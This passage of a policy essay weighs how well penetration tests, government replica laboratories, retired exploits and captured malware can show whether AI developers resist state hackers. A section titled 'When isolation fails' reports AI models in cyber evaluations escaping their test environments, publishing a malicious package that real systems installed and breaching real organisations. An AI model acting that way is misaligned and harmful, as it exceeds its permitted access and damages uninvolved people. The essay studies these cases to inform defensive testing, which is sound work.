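Real routes aren't independent, and this can make a restricted test more informative, because a failure on one route is also evidence about the routes nobody tested. Suppose that half of all such companies are well run and half are badly run. At a well-run company the four routes succeed 5, 5, 5 and 10 per cent of the time, and at a badly run one 55, 55, 55 and 70 per cent. The averages are the same as in the table, but the attacker's overall chance starts at 60 per cent instead of 79, because the weaknesses are concentrated in the same companies. One failed attempt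 on the first route lowers it to 47 per cent, since a company that stops the attempt has a 68 per cent chance of being well run.

How much we can learn from a failed attack depends on which defences the routes share. A strict limit on how fast data can leave the building would obstruct all four, so testers who run into that limit also learn something about the altered server and the recruited employee. If a good email filter stops them, they learn only about attacks by email. I expect a failed attack to show least about the methods that agencies hold back, because states develop those methods to get around the defences that stop everyone else.

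A company's test results can also improve while its actual security gets worse. If it knows the test will exclude hardware, it can move its hardware inspectors' budget to email security, which makes it more likely to pass the test but easier to rob.

### How much should a failure raise confidence?

Most people who read a test result want to know how likely the company is to resist a top state. Suppose, again with invented figures, that this chance is 10 per cent before the test, and that a company that would resist a top state has a 95 per cent chance of surviving the test, since testers sometimes get lucky. If the company survives, the updated chance depends on what share of vulnerable companies would also survive.

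Take 1,000 companies:

1. 100 of them would resist a top state, and 95 of those survive the test.
2. The other 900 are vulnerable. If the test is restricted and half of them survive it anyway, that adds 450 survivors.
3. Of the 545 survivors, 95 would resist a top state. That is about 17 per cent.
4. If the test is at full strength and only a tenth of the vulnerable companies survive it, they add 90 survivors instead of 450. Now 95 out of 185 would resist, or about 51 per cent.

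So surviving the restricted test moves the estimate from 10 per cent to 17, and surviving the full one moves it to 51. Even the full-strength test leaves the question close to a coin toss. The starting estimate matters a great deal too:

| Chance before the test | After surviving a restricted test | After surviving a full-strength test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 17% | 51% |
| 50% | 66% | 90% |

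Repeating the restricted test looks like an easy way to match a full-strength test. If each test independently gave a vulnerable company a one-in-two chance of survival, surviving four in a row would raise the probability that a company is secure from 10 per cent to about 59 per cent, more than surviving one full-strength test would. Nevo's quarterly schedule would provide four tests in a year.

But repeated tests are unlikely to give independent chances of finding a weakness. A company whose only weakness is an administrator whom a foreign service could recruit will survive every test that leaves out recruitment. If all 450 vulnerable survivors are like this, no number of restricted tests can raise the estimated chance that a survivor is secure above 100 in 550, or 18 per cent, however skilled the testers are.

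### Why a restricted test may be enough

A state that can break in with a stolen password has little reason to use a more advanced method. The Defense Science Board made the same point about top-tier attackers in 2013, and the Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*, by Ben Buchanan, explains why. Public tools require less money and training. They also make it harder for investigators to identify the attacker and for defenders who find the tools to trace the attacker's other operations. Even the richest agencies have limited time. Buchanan calls this the "conservation of sophistication", meaning that states have an incentive to use the least sophisticated capability that will do the job.

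Attackers often don't need strong methods to break in. In 2015 the British telecommunications company TalkTalk suffered what it called a "significant and sustained" attack. The police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. The hackers had used SQL injection, an old technique in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input, and basic precautions would have blocked it.

Rob Joyce, who ran NSA's hacking unit, agreed. In his 2016 security conference talk, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, he said that people overrate zero-days. According to The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016), he said that "persistence and focus will get you in without a zero day", and that other ways in were easier, less risky and more productive. He mentioned administrator passwords left in scripts, networks with no internal barriers, and logs that recorded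 suspicious activity nobody followed up.

*Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a more recent advisory from NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from 12 other countries, supports the same conclusion. It describes hackers, known in the security industry as Salt Typhoon among other names, who had been breaking into telecommunications companies and other networks since at least 2021. They were having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws, one of them from 2018, and the agencies had not seen them use any zero-days.

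If states usually work like this, a restricted test copies the attack that a company is most likely to face. A successful restricted test is also almost as strong evidence of weakness as a successful full-strength one. With the invented figures above, a successful restricted attack lowers the estimated chance that the company would resist a top state from 10 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, and a successful full-strength attack lowers it to about 0.6 per cent, a difference too small to justify any agency risking a secret exploit.

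A restricted test can also show what happens after a break-in, because testers can measure detection and response without a secret way in. DOT&E reported in 2019 that it had seen very few cases of rapid detection followed by an effective response. An analysis of four years of military exercises found that red teams preferred stolen logins to software flaws, and DOT&E noted that real attackers like them for the same reason, because they carry less risk of detection. A stolen login looks much the same in the records whether a tester or a real attacker is using it. Joyce advised defenders to watch for legitimate users who suddenly behave strangely, such as by opening data they have never opened before, and a commercial tester can imitate that behavior as well as a spy can.

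### When the easy routes are closed

This is a good argument about most companies, and probably about most AI developers today. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop (2026) said that many laboratories still had security closer to that of a university or a start-up. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says the current defences of most frontier companies leave them vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. If that is right, a competent team with public tools would get into many of these companies, and the companies would learn nearly as much from that test as from one by NSA.

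The argument fails for a company that has closed the easy routes. If a state uses the least sophisticated method that works, as the argument assumes, it will turn to the methods it was saving once the public ones stop working. The Defense Science Board also says that top-tier attackers "will use all capabilities available to them", and Buchanan accepts that hard targets require custom tools. The Equation Group apparently used its program for hiding in hard drive firmware just five times, and a researcher who studied it thought the group was keeping it for somebody very important. The weights of a leading AI model could well be important enough to justify using such a tool.

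Joyce's remark applies more narrowly than people who quote it tend to notice. In the fuller version from Good Morning America, he is talking about "these big corporate networks, these large networks". A few isolated servers, with a supervisor watching everyone who goes near them, are a different kind of target. Joyce also said that NSA held very few zero-days, which the agency had reasons to want people to believe. That may have been true, but according to the Washington Post, NSA was using EternalBlue at the time, and even one exploit of that quality can be very useful.

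The evidence on Salt Typhoon is also weaker than it looks. The agencies expected the hackers to adapt as their targets fixed known flaws, and described how the hackers first got in as a "critical information gap". Failing to observe a zero-day is a bit like failing to get in during a test, because either result may mean that there was nothing to find or that the people looking couldn't see it.

Attackers appear to turn to more advanced methods when simple ones stop working. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 78 the year before. They attributed at least ten to Chinese espionage groups, double the number for 2024 but fewer than the 12 in 2023. As phone makers blocked simpler attacks, some attackers combined more flaws to get the same access. Just over half of the zero-days attributed to state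 espionage groups targeted security products and network edge devices, many of which can't run the software that would detect a break-in. An AI developer with good security will have many such devices.

Claiming that a company has reached SL5 means claiming that the easy routes of attack are closed and that the hard ones probably are too. A test that leaves out the strongest methods can only check the easy routes. It can reveal that a company has not reached SL5, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the company has.

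The argument about detection has a similar limit. A test with stolen logins shows whether the company notices a stolen login, but not whether it would notice an implant that a state had built to avoid its particular sensors. An attacker who has such an implant may not need to behave strangely.

Testers should try public methods on a company first and keep testing with them until they stop working. An agency has to decide whether to risk a secret method only after that, and for now, probably very few companies would reach that point.

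### What a test report should state

Herley's remedy for an untestable claim is to spell out the conditions under which evidence would prove it wrong. A phrase such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker" doesn't do this, because anyone can say after the fact that the attacker was or wasn't sufficiently motivated. "Withstood a state-level attack" has the same fault. A useful report would state at least the following:

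- Methods. The report should say which methods the testers used and which they left out. An agency may not want to list what it withheld, since the list would reveal what it has. It can avoid this by going through RAND's 38 public attack vectors and marking each one as tested or not tested, which gives away nothing about why.
- Time. This includes preparation as well as days on the network, since too little preparation was part of what held back the Army's team in 2018.
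- Access. A team that started with an employee's login and failed has shown more than a team that started from the public internet and failed.
- Attacker class. The report should name the strongest class on RAND's scale that the test fairly represents, and say that the result doesn't apply to anything above it.

It should also say where the attack stopped. If the defenders spotted the testers and threw them out three times, that is much better evidence than if the testers were still making progress undetected when the contract ran out.

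For an invented test, the summary might read:

After four weeks of preparation, twelve testers spent ten weeks trying to copy a dummy file, starting with an ordinary employee's login. They failed, and the security team detected them on day 16 and day 41. They used no unpublished software flaws, altered hardware, physical entry or recruited staff, so the result does not apply to attackers who use those methods.

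A later test could prove this company wrong about its defences. If it claimed, based on the first test, that a similar team would need more than ten weeks to get in, and the next such team got in after six, the claim would be false.

Twelve testers working for ten weeks are roughly comparable to a crime syndicate, the attacker class RAND calls OC3. But RAND expects such a group to do well with individual zero-days, and these testers used none, so the report can't claim to cover OC3 in full. The company could accept the narrower claim or fill the gap by letting the testers use an AI model to look for new flaws.

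A result also goes out of date. DOT&E wrote in 2019 that attackers can turn most new flaws into working attacks within 30 days, and Charrier and colleagues expected AI to speed up that work in 2026. The report should give the date of the test and list any earlier findings the company still hasn't fixed. Joyce said that when NSA's testers return to a network after two years, they start with the flaws they reported last time, and that a surprising number are still there. But at one military command in 2018, staff took no more than 60 days to fix every flaw an assessment had found, and the assessors came back to check.

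Companies will be tempted to leave most of this out. Buchanan describes how victims of break-ins exaggerate their attackers' skill because doing so makes the loss look unavoidable. A company that has survived a test has a similar reason to exaggerate its testers' skill. The agency and the company should therefore agree on the wording before the test begins, while neither knows the result.

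## Can agencies use their classified tools on replicas instead?

An agency that won't risk an exploit on a company's live network can still try it on a copy. The company, or the firms that supply it, would send a government laboratory the same equipment it uses itself:

- servers and their accelerators, the chips that do most of the computing for AI
- switches and firewalls
- management controllers, the small computers inside servers that let administrators control them remotely
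- key-storage modules, hardened devices that hold encryption keys
- the exact software versions that run on all of these

Specially briefed staff would then attack the equipment in a closed laboratory. No company engineer would see the logs, no antivirus product would send a sample to its maker, and a spy on the company's network would have nothing to record. The team could also crash the same server repeatedly, which no company would allow on a machine in use. Afterwards the laboratory would keep or destroy the equipment, because a returned server might carry traces of the attack.

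Attackers already test their tools on replicas. The New York Times reported in January 2011 that Israel had tested Stuxnet at its Dimona nuclear site on centrifuges like Iran's. An agency that writes exploits for common servers presumably owns some. But it can't buy a company's internal software and settings, so it would need the company's help to replicate them. The agency would do better to request a whole rack than one controller, because requesting a single part would reveal where it expected to get in.

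### What government laboratories have done before

In March 2007 the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator to show what a cyberattack could do to the power grid. A generator has to turn in step with the grid it feeds. The researchers opened the generator's circuit breaker, let the machine drift out of step, and closed the breaker again. The grid then forced the shaft back into step. The laboratory had damaged a small motor in the same way in 2006, according to Control Global's *18 years later*. A separate Control Global article describes the 2007 machine, which had a 5,000-horsepower engine. The engine seized, the coupling broke, and the laboratory scrapped the whole unit.

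The Aurora test answered a narrow question about physics. It didn't show that a hacker could reach the breaker. The researchers used the protective relays' existing settings without hacking the relays, and they didn't attack over the internet. They used only the generator's own breaker, to protect other equipment on the laboratory's grid, but a real attacker could have chosen another.

The result didn't lead to quick repairs. Control Global's *Why has Aurora become so political* describes how the industry resisted. The Pentagon, which needs civilian power for its bases, supported two utilities that installed protective hardware, to show that the hardware wouldn't make the supply less reliable. The test didn't stay secret. CNN broadcast a video of it within months, and in 2014 the Department of Homeland Security mistakenly released more than 800 pages about it after someone asked for records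 on an unrelated hacking campaign also called Aurora. A closed laboratory stops outsiders from logging an attack, but the agency still has to protect its records of the test.

The UK tried an arrangement closer to what an AI developer would need. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where staff with British security clearances examined its products. Huawei paid for the centre, and from 2014 a board chaired by a senior GCHQ official published yearly reports on it.

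The board's 2019 report said the centre had passed several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators the year before. One release of the software for a mobile base station contained 70 full copies of the encryption library OpenSSL, in four different versions. GCHQ's cybersecurity arm blamed poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had planted the flaws.

Huawei let the centre see its source code, but the centre couldn't show that this was the code running in British networks. Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software didn't reliably produce the same result twice, so the staff couldn't rebuild a program and compare it with the one an operator had installed. The board could therefore offer only limited assurance.

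An AI developer could avoid much of this problem by making its own builds repeatable. It could also send the laboratory a cryptographic fingerprint of the software on its live machines. If the fingerprint matches the one from the laboratory's copy, the software is almost certainly the same. The developer would need its suppliers' help with firmware it can't read, and a software fingerprint can't prove that two chips are identical.

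The Pentagon has closed networks called cyber ranges, where teams can practise attack and defence. DOT&E says it uses range events partly for threats that "may not be appropriate for operational networks". It doesn't specify the threats, which could be either destructive malware or secret exploits. On the National Cyber Range, the best known of these networks, testers can release live malware and wipe the machines afterwards. In 2023 DOT&E was helping to set up a permanent range for attacks on AI systems, where red teams could train on models still in development.

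That year it was paying for a detailed virtual copy of some older systems in nuclear command and control. The real systems don't have enough spare capacity to be tested while they work. With a copy, red teams could attempt attacks that would be difficult on the real network, and engineers could try out defences and decide where to put sensors. Nobody had yet checked that the copy behaved like the original, so a successful attack on it would have proved little about the real systems.

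These examples suggest that a classified laboratory for AI equipment would be practical, but they are weaker evidence that agencies would use their best exploits there. The Idaho researchers wanted to avoid damaging a working power station, Britain wanted to know whether it could trust a supplier, and the nuclear commanders couldn't interrupt their work. None of these facilities has been publicly reported to have been built to protect a secret method of attack.

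### Did NSA test Mythos on a copy of its own systems?

A June 2026 story would be a much better precedent if it were true. Kiteworks' *When AI Becomes the Red Team*, a blog post by a data security vendor, says that the NSA put Anthropic's Mythos model inside a replica of its classified environment, where the model found and linked vulnerabilities within hours. The post attributes this to unnamed security professionals and a clarification by Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist.

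News organisations have reported less than this. The Associated Press story *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) relies on an anonymous US official, who said that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had run tests together and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, though this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) summarises what Joshi posted. A US official had told Joshi that Senator Warner misunderstood NSA's director, and that the work was part of a red-team effort to test the security of internal networks.

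Together, the two reports support the claim that an authorised team used Mythos to look for flaws in sensitive government systems and quickly found some, but they don't support Warner's statement that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems". Neither report mentions a replica, so the team may have worked on live networks, copies or both. If it used only copies, its quick success wouldn't show whether NSA's defenders would have noticed the team on a live network.

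### Testbeds for AI companies

Nevo proposes replicas as well as live exercises. Either CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, or the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would maintain testbeds where specialists could try to break into AI hardware and study its stray emissions. Neither body would automatically have access to NSA's compartmented information. NSA would have to send its own staff or run part of the site before anyone could use classified tools there.

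Nevo also wants the Defense or Energy Department to build small prototype data centres that run models but don't train them, and to test SL5 components there. A prototype with guards, technicians and a working cooling system would be a far better copy than a few racks in a laboratory. But Nevo also wants these sites to handle sensitive government work, and once they did, testers could no longer crash systems freely.

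Agencies could plausibly use their classified tools on replicas, because AI developers and government laboratories already cooperate closely. For example, Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*.

Banerjee and Aarne would use replicas only for the machine-learning half of their programme, running a copy of the training pipeline on isolated computers. Attacking a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars of computing. They accept that this gives up some realism and are "not confident" that the test infrastructure would be realistic enough.

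A test of theft wouldn't put a model at risk in this way, but any copy an agency attacked with its classified tools might still be unrealistic.

They also suggest giving the attackers every advantage at first, such as full access and knowledge of the defences, and removing these advantages round by round until the defenders can stop the attack. This would suit a classified laboratory well. If a secret exploit works only when the team already has an administrator's password, a foreign state with the same exploit would have to steal a password first, and the company can protect passwords without knowing anything about the exploit.

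### What a copy leaves out

A company can replicate only what it knows it has, so the replica it sends would leave out a forgotten test server or a firewall exception that somebody added for one night and never removed. Copying settings directly from live machines would capture some of these errors, but not those on machines missing from the inventory. Joyce, who ran NSA's hacking unit, considered this kind of mistake more useful to an attacker than zero-days.

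The replica also leaves out the company's staff, so the test can't show whether an employee would fall for a deceptive phone call or dismiss an alert. The laboratory could partly make up for this by recording the traces of its attack and having cleared analysts run the company's detection rules over them. That would show whether the rules could produce an alert, but not whether anyone would act on it. A thinking opponent greatly changed the results of DOT&E's 2016 trials of offensive tools, and there is little reason to expect a smaller change when the target is an AI developer.

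Two servers with the same model number can contain parts from different factories. If a foreign state had put an implant in the company's servers, the laboratory's new ones might well not contain it. The Huawei centre faced a related problem in 2020, when American sanctions were about to force Huawei to find other sources of chips. British officials concluded that they could no longer be confident of managing the risk from its future equipment, and the government ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

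Even a perfect replica goes out of date. As an invented example, suppose that each week there is a 3 per cent chance that the company changes something that would stop the exploit from working. After six months, there is only about a 45 per cent chance that the laboratory's result still holds. The laboratory could install each update as it comes out, but it would need a permanent staff and someone at the company to tell it about each change.

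These omissions mostly make a replica harder to attack than the real network, since it lacks the company's mistakes. But the replica also lacks guards and analysts, which makes it easier to attack, so a laboratory can't simply adjust its results in one direction.

### From one component to the whole route

A laboratory can still measure one thing that a public test can't, which is whether a secret exploit defeats a particular component. Testers can combine that with results from the live network. The figures in this example are invented, and each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded:

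| Step towards the weights | Where testers measure it | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the office network | Live test with public methods | 50% |
| Reach the network for management controllers | Live test with public methods | 40% |
| Take over a controller with a secret exploit | Classified laboratory | 80% |
| Copy the weights out before anyone intervenes | Live test that starts from a controller | 30% |

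Multiplying the four gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 4.8 per cent. If the company had previously put an attacker's chance against the controller at 20 per cent, its estimate for the whole route would have been 1.2 per cent, so the laboratory result quadruples it. The agency should then allow for differences between the copy and the live system. If there is a one-in-four chance that the live controllers have settings that block the exploit, the third figure falls to 60 per cent and the total to 3.6 per cent.

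The company can use this without learning about the flaw. If it improves its monitoring so that the last step succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, the total falls from 4.8 per cent to 0.8 per cent, even though the controllers are as weak as before.

The last step needs a leg-up, which means giving ordinary testers access to one controller on the live network and having them start there. These testers don't need clearance. The starting point would hint at what the laboratory had found, but the agency could obscure this by asking for the same test from a firewall, a key-storage module and a few other places.

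A failed attack in the laboratory is harder to interpret. It may mean that the component is strong, that the copy differs from the original in some way that matters, or that a rival has a better exploit than the agency. The third figure should therefore fall after one, but not to zero.

### What can the laboratory tell the company?

If the laboratory finds that a controller is vulnerable, it has several choices:

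- It can name the flaw so that the maker can patch it, which costs the agency the exploit. Anyone can also compare the old software with the new to find out what changed.
- It can recommend a barrier, such as a separate network for all management controllers that only a few computers can reach. NSA and CISA published similar advice for everyone in June 2023, so repeating it to one company would give little away.
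- It can recommend a different product. This reveals which product has the problem but not what the problem is, and the company's buyers will want to know why they are replacing 10,000 controllers that seem to work.
- It can report only that the component failed, and leave the company to strengthen the steps before and after it.

Developers can fix a weakness without explaining it, as IBM did in the 1970s when it designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for government and commercial use. IBM's designers had discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, which NSA already knew about, and they chose the cipher's internal tables to resist it. After discussions with NSA, IBM kept the reason for this choice secret to avoid revealing the attack. Academic researchers published the technique around 1990, and Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, confirmed the history in 1994.

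Users of the cipher had the protection for well over a decade before the public knew what it was for. But many cryptographers suspected that the unexplained tables hid a weakness for NSA to exploit. Their suspicion was reasonable, because NSA had also favoured a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break. An AI developer might hesitate for the same reason if it received unexplained instructions from an agency known for breaking into computers. IBM's designers did know what they were defending against, so an agency might likewise brief one or two of the developer's engineers, if the rules of the compartment allow it.

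Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results of their exercises and share anonymised lessons with the other participating companies. Removing a company's name protects its reputation but not the exploit, because a lesson precise enough for five companies to make the same repair also shows them the flaw.

A barrier is usually the best first recommendation, because it requires little of the agency and may also stop attacks nobody has thought of. It isn't enough when the vulnerable component is itself the barrier, as a key-storage module is. The agency must then either reveal the flaw or leave the company relying on a device the agency knows it can break.

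### When isolation fails

An exploit that escapes from a laboratory could reach the networks that the laboratory was supposed to keep it away from. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models attacked real organisations during tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of data. The model was told that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

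In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public site from which most people install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Another model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica. It stopped its attack once it realised the mistake.

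No one at Anthropic noticed the incidents at the time. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started looking after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test through a zero-day. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which supplied the test environments, had known about the open connection. The two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by then hadn't detected the attacks either. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which happened in January and came to light only in August.

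The same mistake couldn't happen in quite the same way in a laboratory with no cable to the outside. But the Pentagon's ranges can link several sites, and some commercial equipment tries to contact its maker for updates or licence checks, so a classified laboratory might have more connections than its designers intended. Anthropic says it would have helped to check every path to the internet beforehand and monitor the tests as they ran.

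A realistic replica adds to the danger, because a tester who strays outside it may not notice. One fictional company in Anthropic's tests shared its name with a real website, and Claude attacked the real company using basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. If it had used a classified exploit, the company's logs might now contain a copy.

An agency that lets an AI model attack the replica with secret exploits would also risk the model escaping. OpenAI's models needed only one zero-day to get out, and this model would start with several. The agency could keep the model on machines physically isolated from every other network. People could still carry things out, as Williams did when he took Trenchant's exploits on a portable drive, so the laboratory would have to search its staff as well as check for network connections.

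## How far do retired exploits and captured foreign tools close the gap?

Retired exploits and captured foreign tools close part of the gap. Testers who can't bring an agency's current secrets onto a company's live network can still copy the methods of known foreign hackers, use exploits for patched flaws, or run malware taken from other states. Such tests show how defenders cope with a break-in, but reveal little about the flaws a rival knows of today. Since the spring of 2026, testers have also been able to ask an AI model for new exploits, which for software probably closes more of the gap than all the older methods combined.

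### Copying a known group's steps

In adversary emulation, a red team repeats the observed steps of a real hacking group. Most plans draw on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' behaviour maintained by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The catalogue separates tactics, which are goals such as stealing passwords, from techniques, which are ways of reaching them. According to MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans*, planners work roughly like this:

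1. They choose a group and collect the public reports about it.
2. They match the behaviour in the reports to techniques in the catalogue.
3. They study what the group's own tools can do, and list commands in common red-team tools that have the same effect.
4. They put the steps in order, from the first break-in to the theft of data.

The last step involves the most guesswork, because few reports describe how attackers chain techniques together. MITRE filled the gaps from general red-teaming experience, and its *APT3 Adversary Emulation Plan* (2018) acknowledges using "best-estimates" where intelligence on the Chinese group ran out.

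Ferraz and de Souza (2025) found in *The Procedural Semantics Gap in Structured CTI* that only 35.6 per cent of the catalogue's techniques for corporate networks appear in any recorded campaign. The structured entries also don't give the order of the steps or the conditions each one needs. Ferraz and de Souza emulated two campaigns, but only after supplying the missing details themselves. Two red teams that say they are emulating the same group may therefore run quite different attacks.

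The best-known public example is an emulation of APT29, a group that analysts link to the Russian government. MITRE (2020) ran it against 21 security products, whose makers paid for the evaluation. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts 134 steps, 53 techniques and 3,982 detections, or about 190 per product. A product could score several detections on one step, so the total doesn't show what share of the attack each product caught. A detection could also mean only that the product had recorded an event, without recognising it as malicious.

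Vendors have described such results generously. After the next round, CrowdStrike claimed to have detected all 20 steps of the attack. Shen and colleagues point out that those steps contained 174 smaller ones. CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of them and raised no alarm for 88 of the 152 it detected. Readers would need to know what an AI developer counted to judge its claim that it withstood an emulation of APT29.

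But emulation can find weaknesses without using secrets. In the 2022 round, 21 of 22 products blocked an attack that started with a malicious Word document, but only 12 blocked an attacker who copied a disk and system settings much as an administrator might. MITRE (2025) also attacked cloud infrastructure for the first time, which is useful to AI developers that rent their computing.

### Retired exploits

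A retired exploit uses a once-secret flaw that the product's maker has since patched. The testers install an unpatched copy of the product on the company's network and break in through it. They can then see whether the defenders notice and contain a break-in they had no warning of.

EternalBlue would be a poor choice for a test, because any serious security product recognises it. An agency should have better retired exploits in its archive, such as those that stopped working because the software's maker happened to rewrite the code, without learning that anyone was using the flaw. Nobody outside the agency has analysed these exploits, so no security company has written signatures for them.

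The test can't show whether the company's current products contain unknown flaws, because the testers created the opening themselves by adding an unpatched copy of the software. Real attackers could use that opening too, so the company should make the copy reachable only from the testers' computers and remove it after the test.

No government red team has publicly reported using retired exploits like this, but AI researchers do something similar to measure their models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that gives a model an old version of V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and the patch for one of its flaws. The model has to write a working exploit for the old version. Anthropic's Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process for 21 of the 41 flaws. The benchmark had no defender, so it measured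 only the attacker's performance.

Testers may not need an agency's archive. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, gave the same model a list of 100 known flaws in Linux. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. A commercial tester could do the same with any published patch. Signatures written for earlier exploits might miss a new exploit for an old flaw.

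### When a retired tool is still sensitive

An agency may have good reasons to hide an exploit even after the patch comes out:

- Its newer tools may share code with the old one, as Coruna did with Triangulation, so an engineer who had studied the old tool could recognise them.
- The agency may never have admitted the operations in which it used the tool. An engineer who recognised it from an old incident would learn who was responsible, and the victim might have been an ally.
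- Some foreign targets may not have installed the patch, so the exploit may still be in use.
- The tool may show how long the agency knew about a flaw without telling the maker.
- It may belong partly to someone else, such as an allied service.

The agency can avoid most of these problems by pointing the testers to a flaw that is already public and letting them write their own exploit. This reveals almost nothing, but the testers do not get whatever made the agency's version hard to detect.

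### The CIA's library of borrowed techniques

The CIA has reused other hackers' methods for its own operations. Its UMBRAGE team kept a library of techniques "borrowed from in-the-wild malware", according to a leaked document quoted in Vice's *The CIA Allegedly ‘Borrows’ Code From Public Malware Samples*. WikiLeaks said the library let the CIA make its attacks look like the work of other states.

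The Intercept's *WikiLeaks Files Show the CIA Repurposing Hacking Code to Save Time* (2017) found no support for that in the files. The team seems to have written short pieces of code that imitated what other tools did, such as recording keystrokes, wiping data or getting past antivirus software. CIA developers could combine these pieces quickly. According to the document, they worked this way because large tools with many features are costly and "can have significant CI [counterintelligence] value", meaning that a rival who caught such a tool could learn a lot from it.

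A red team has the same reason to prefer small pieces of imitated code. A library like this could give the team realistic tools that don't point to a particular agency, as long as the CIA hadn't used the same pieces abroad. But the security researcher Robert Graham told The Intercept that everything the documents referred to was "extremely public code", so the library shows little about how to imitate a top state's private tools.

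### Foreign malware that Cyber Command collects

US Cyber Command has a supply of tools that came directly from foreign hackers. In what it calls hunt-forward missions, its staff search partner countries' networks for intruders. The first missions, in Ukraine, Montenegro and North Macedonia, brought back Russian malware shortly before the 2018 US midterm elections, according to The Record's *As Cyber Command evolves, its novel malware alert system fades away*. On 5 November that year, the command posted its first sample on VirusTotal, a website where researchers share suspicious files, according to its announcement, *New CNMF initiative shares malware samples with cybersecurity industry* (2018).

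More samples from Russia, Iran and North Korea followed. One was ComRAT, which CISA (2020) attributed to the Russian-sponsored group Turla. Vice obtained documents showing that analysts first judged each sample's "uniqueness and suitability for release" and had it declassified if necessary. One purpose was to hinder the hackers by quickly getting antivirus software to detect their tools.

That purpose makes a published sample a weak test. Antivirus companies write signatures for it, so a red team that runs it unchanged mostly learns whether the tested company's antivirus software is up to date. An unpublished sample would be a better test, and Cyber Command probably has some. Its 22 missions in 2023 collected more than 90 samples, and by 2024 it had not published any for almost two years, although it still shared them privately. But delaying that sharing so that a red team could use a sample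 first would leave other victims unprotected.

A captured tool can also reveal how the agency captured it. Malware often contains a server address or an encryption key, and its owners may have used that key on only one victim. If the tool leaked from a test, the owners could work out which network the Americans had searched. The leak would do more harm if NSA had copied the tool from the owners' own server, because they would learn that NSA had access to it. The testers should replace these details anyway, because otherwise the malware might try to connect to its owners' server from inside an AI developer's network.

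### How the Pentagon copies foreign weapons

The Pentagon has a much more developed system for copying physical weapons. Its operational test office and the Defense Intelligence Agency jointly run an office that helps obtain foreign equipment for tests and checks how far each copy differs from the real weapon. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, the joint office's database covers more than 2,000 copies, models, targets and pieces of foreign equipment. The threats it names are mostly weapons such as missiles, torpedoes and tanks. In the year to September 2025, the joint office's cyber work consisted mainly of assessments and briefings, more than 75 of them for the test office's staff. The Army's Threat Systems Management Office, which also provides imitation threats, has helped coordinate long red-team campaigns.

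Emulation plans could use the same kind of check. Someone with access to secret intelligence on APT29 could grade MITRE's public plan, finding, for example, that it copies the group's movement inside networks fairly well but copies how it gets in poorly. Companies would then know how much to trust the test without learning what the plan had left out.

### The Air Force's secret MiGs

From 1977 to 1988, a secret US Air Force squadron in the Nevada desert flew Soviet-designed MiG fighters against American aircrews in a programme called Constant Peg. According to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *CONSTANT PEG*, the programme made more than 15,000 flights and trained almost 6,000 aircrew. Other squadrons already flew American aircraft using Soviet tactics, which is close to what MITRE does with APT29. The real MiGs also showed pilots how small the aircraft looked and how sharply they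 turned, and let them get over the shock of seeing one before they met it in war.

Captured equipment is hard to use without its makers' help. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Constant Peg* (2007) describes how the squadron worked without manuals and with few spare parts. When it ran short of MiG-21 brakes, it sent worn ones away to be copied, and six weeks later received new brakes that reproduced the wear. People who copy malware can make the same mistake, as APT31 seems to have done when it kept the useless Windows 2000 code from NSA's exploit.

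The comparison fails because a MiG stayed dangerous after the Americans had learned how it flew. The Soviet Union couldn't redesign thousands of aircraft in a week, so the pilots were practising against aircraft they might still meet. A hacking group can replace a tool within days of finding out that someone else has it, and one patch can make an exploit useless on every updated machine. Defenders who practise against captured malware may therefore be preparing for a tool its owners have already dropped.

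The comparison works better for secrecy. Aircrews promised in writing to keep quiet about the MiGs, and the Air Force acknowledged the programme only in November 2006. How it had obtained the aircraft was still classified the following spring. An agency can therefore show a captured weapon to thousands of people and still protect its source. But the people who saw the MiGs were in the military and risked their careers if they talked, whereas an AI developer's engineers would have less to lose.

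### Public reports describe the operations that failed

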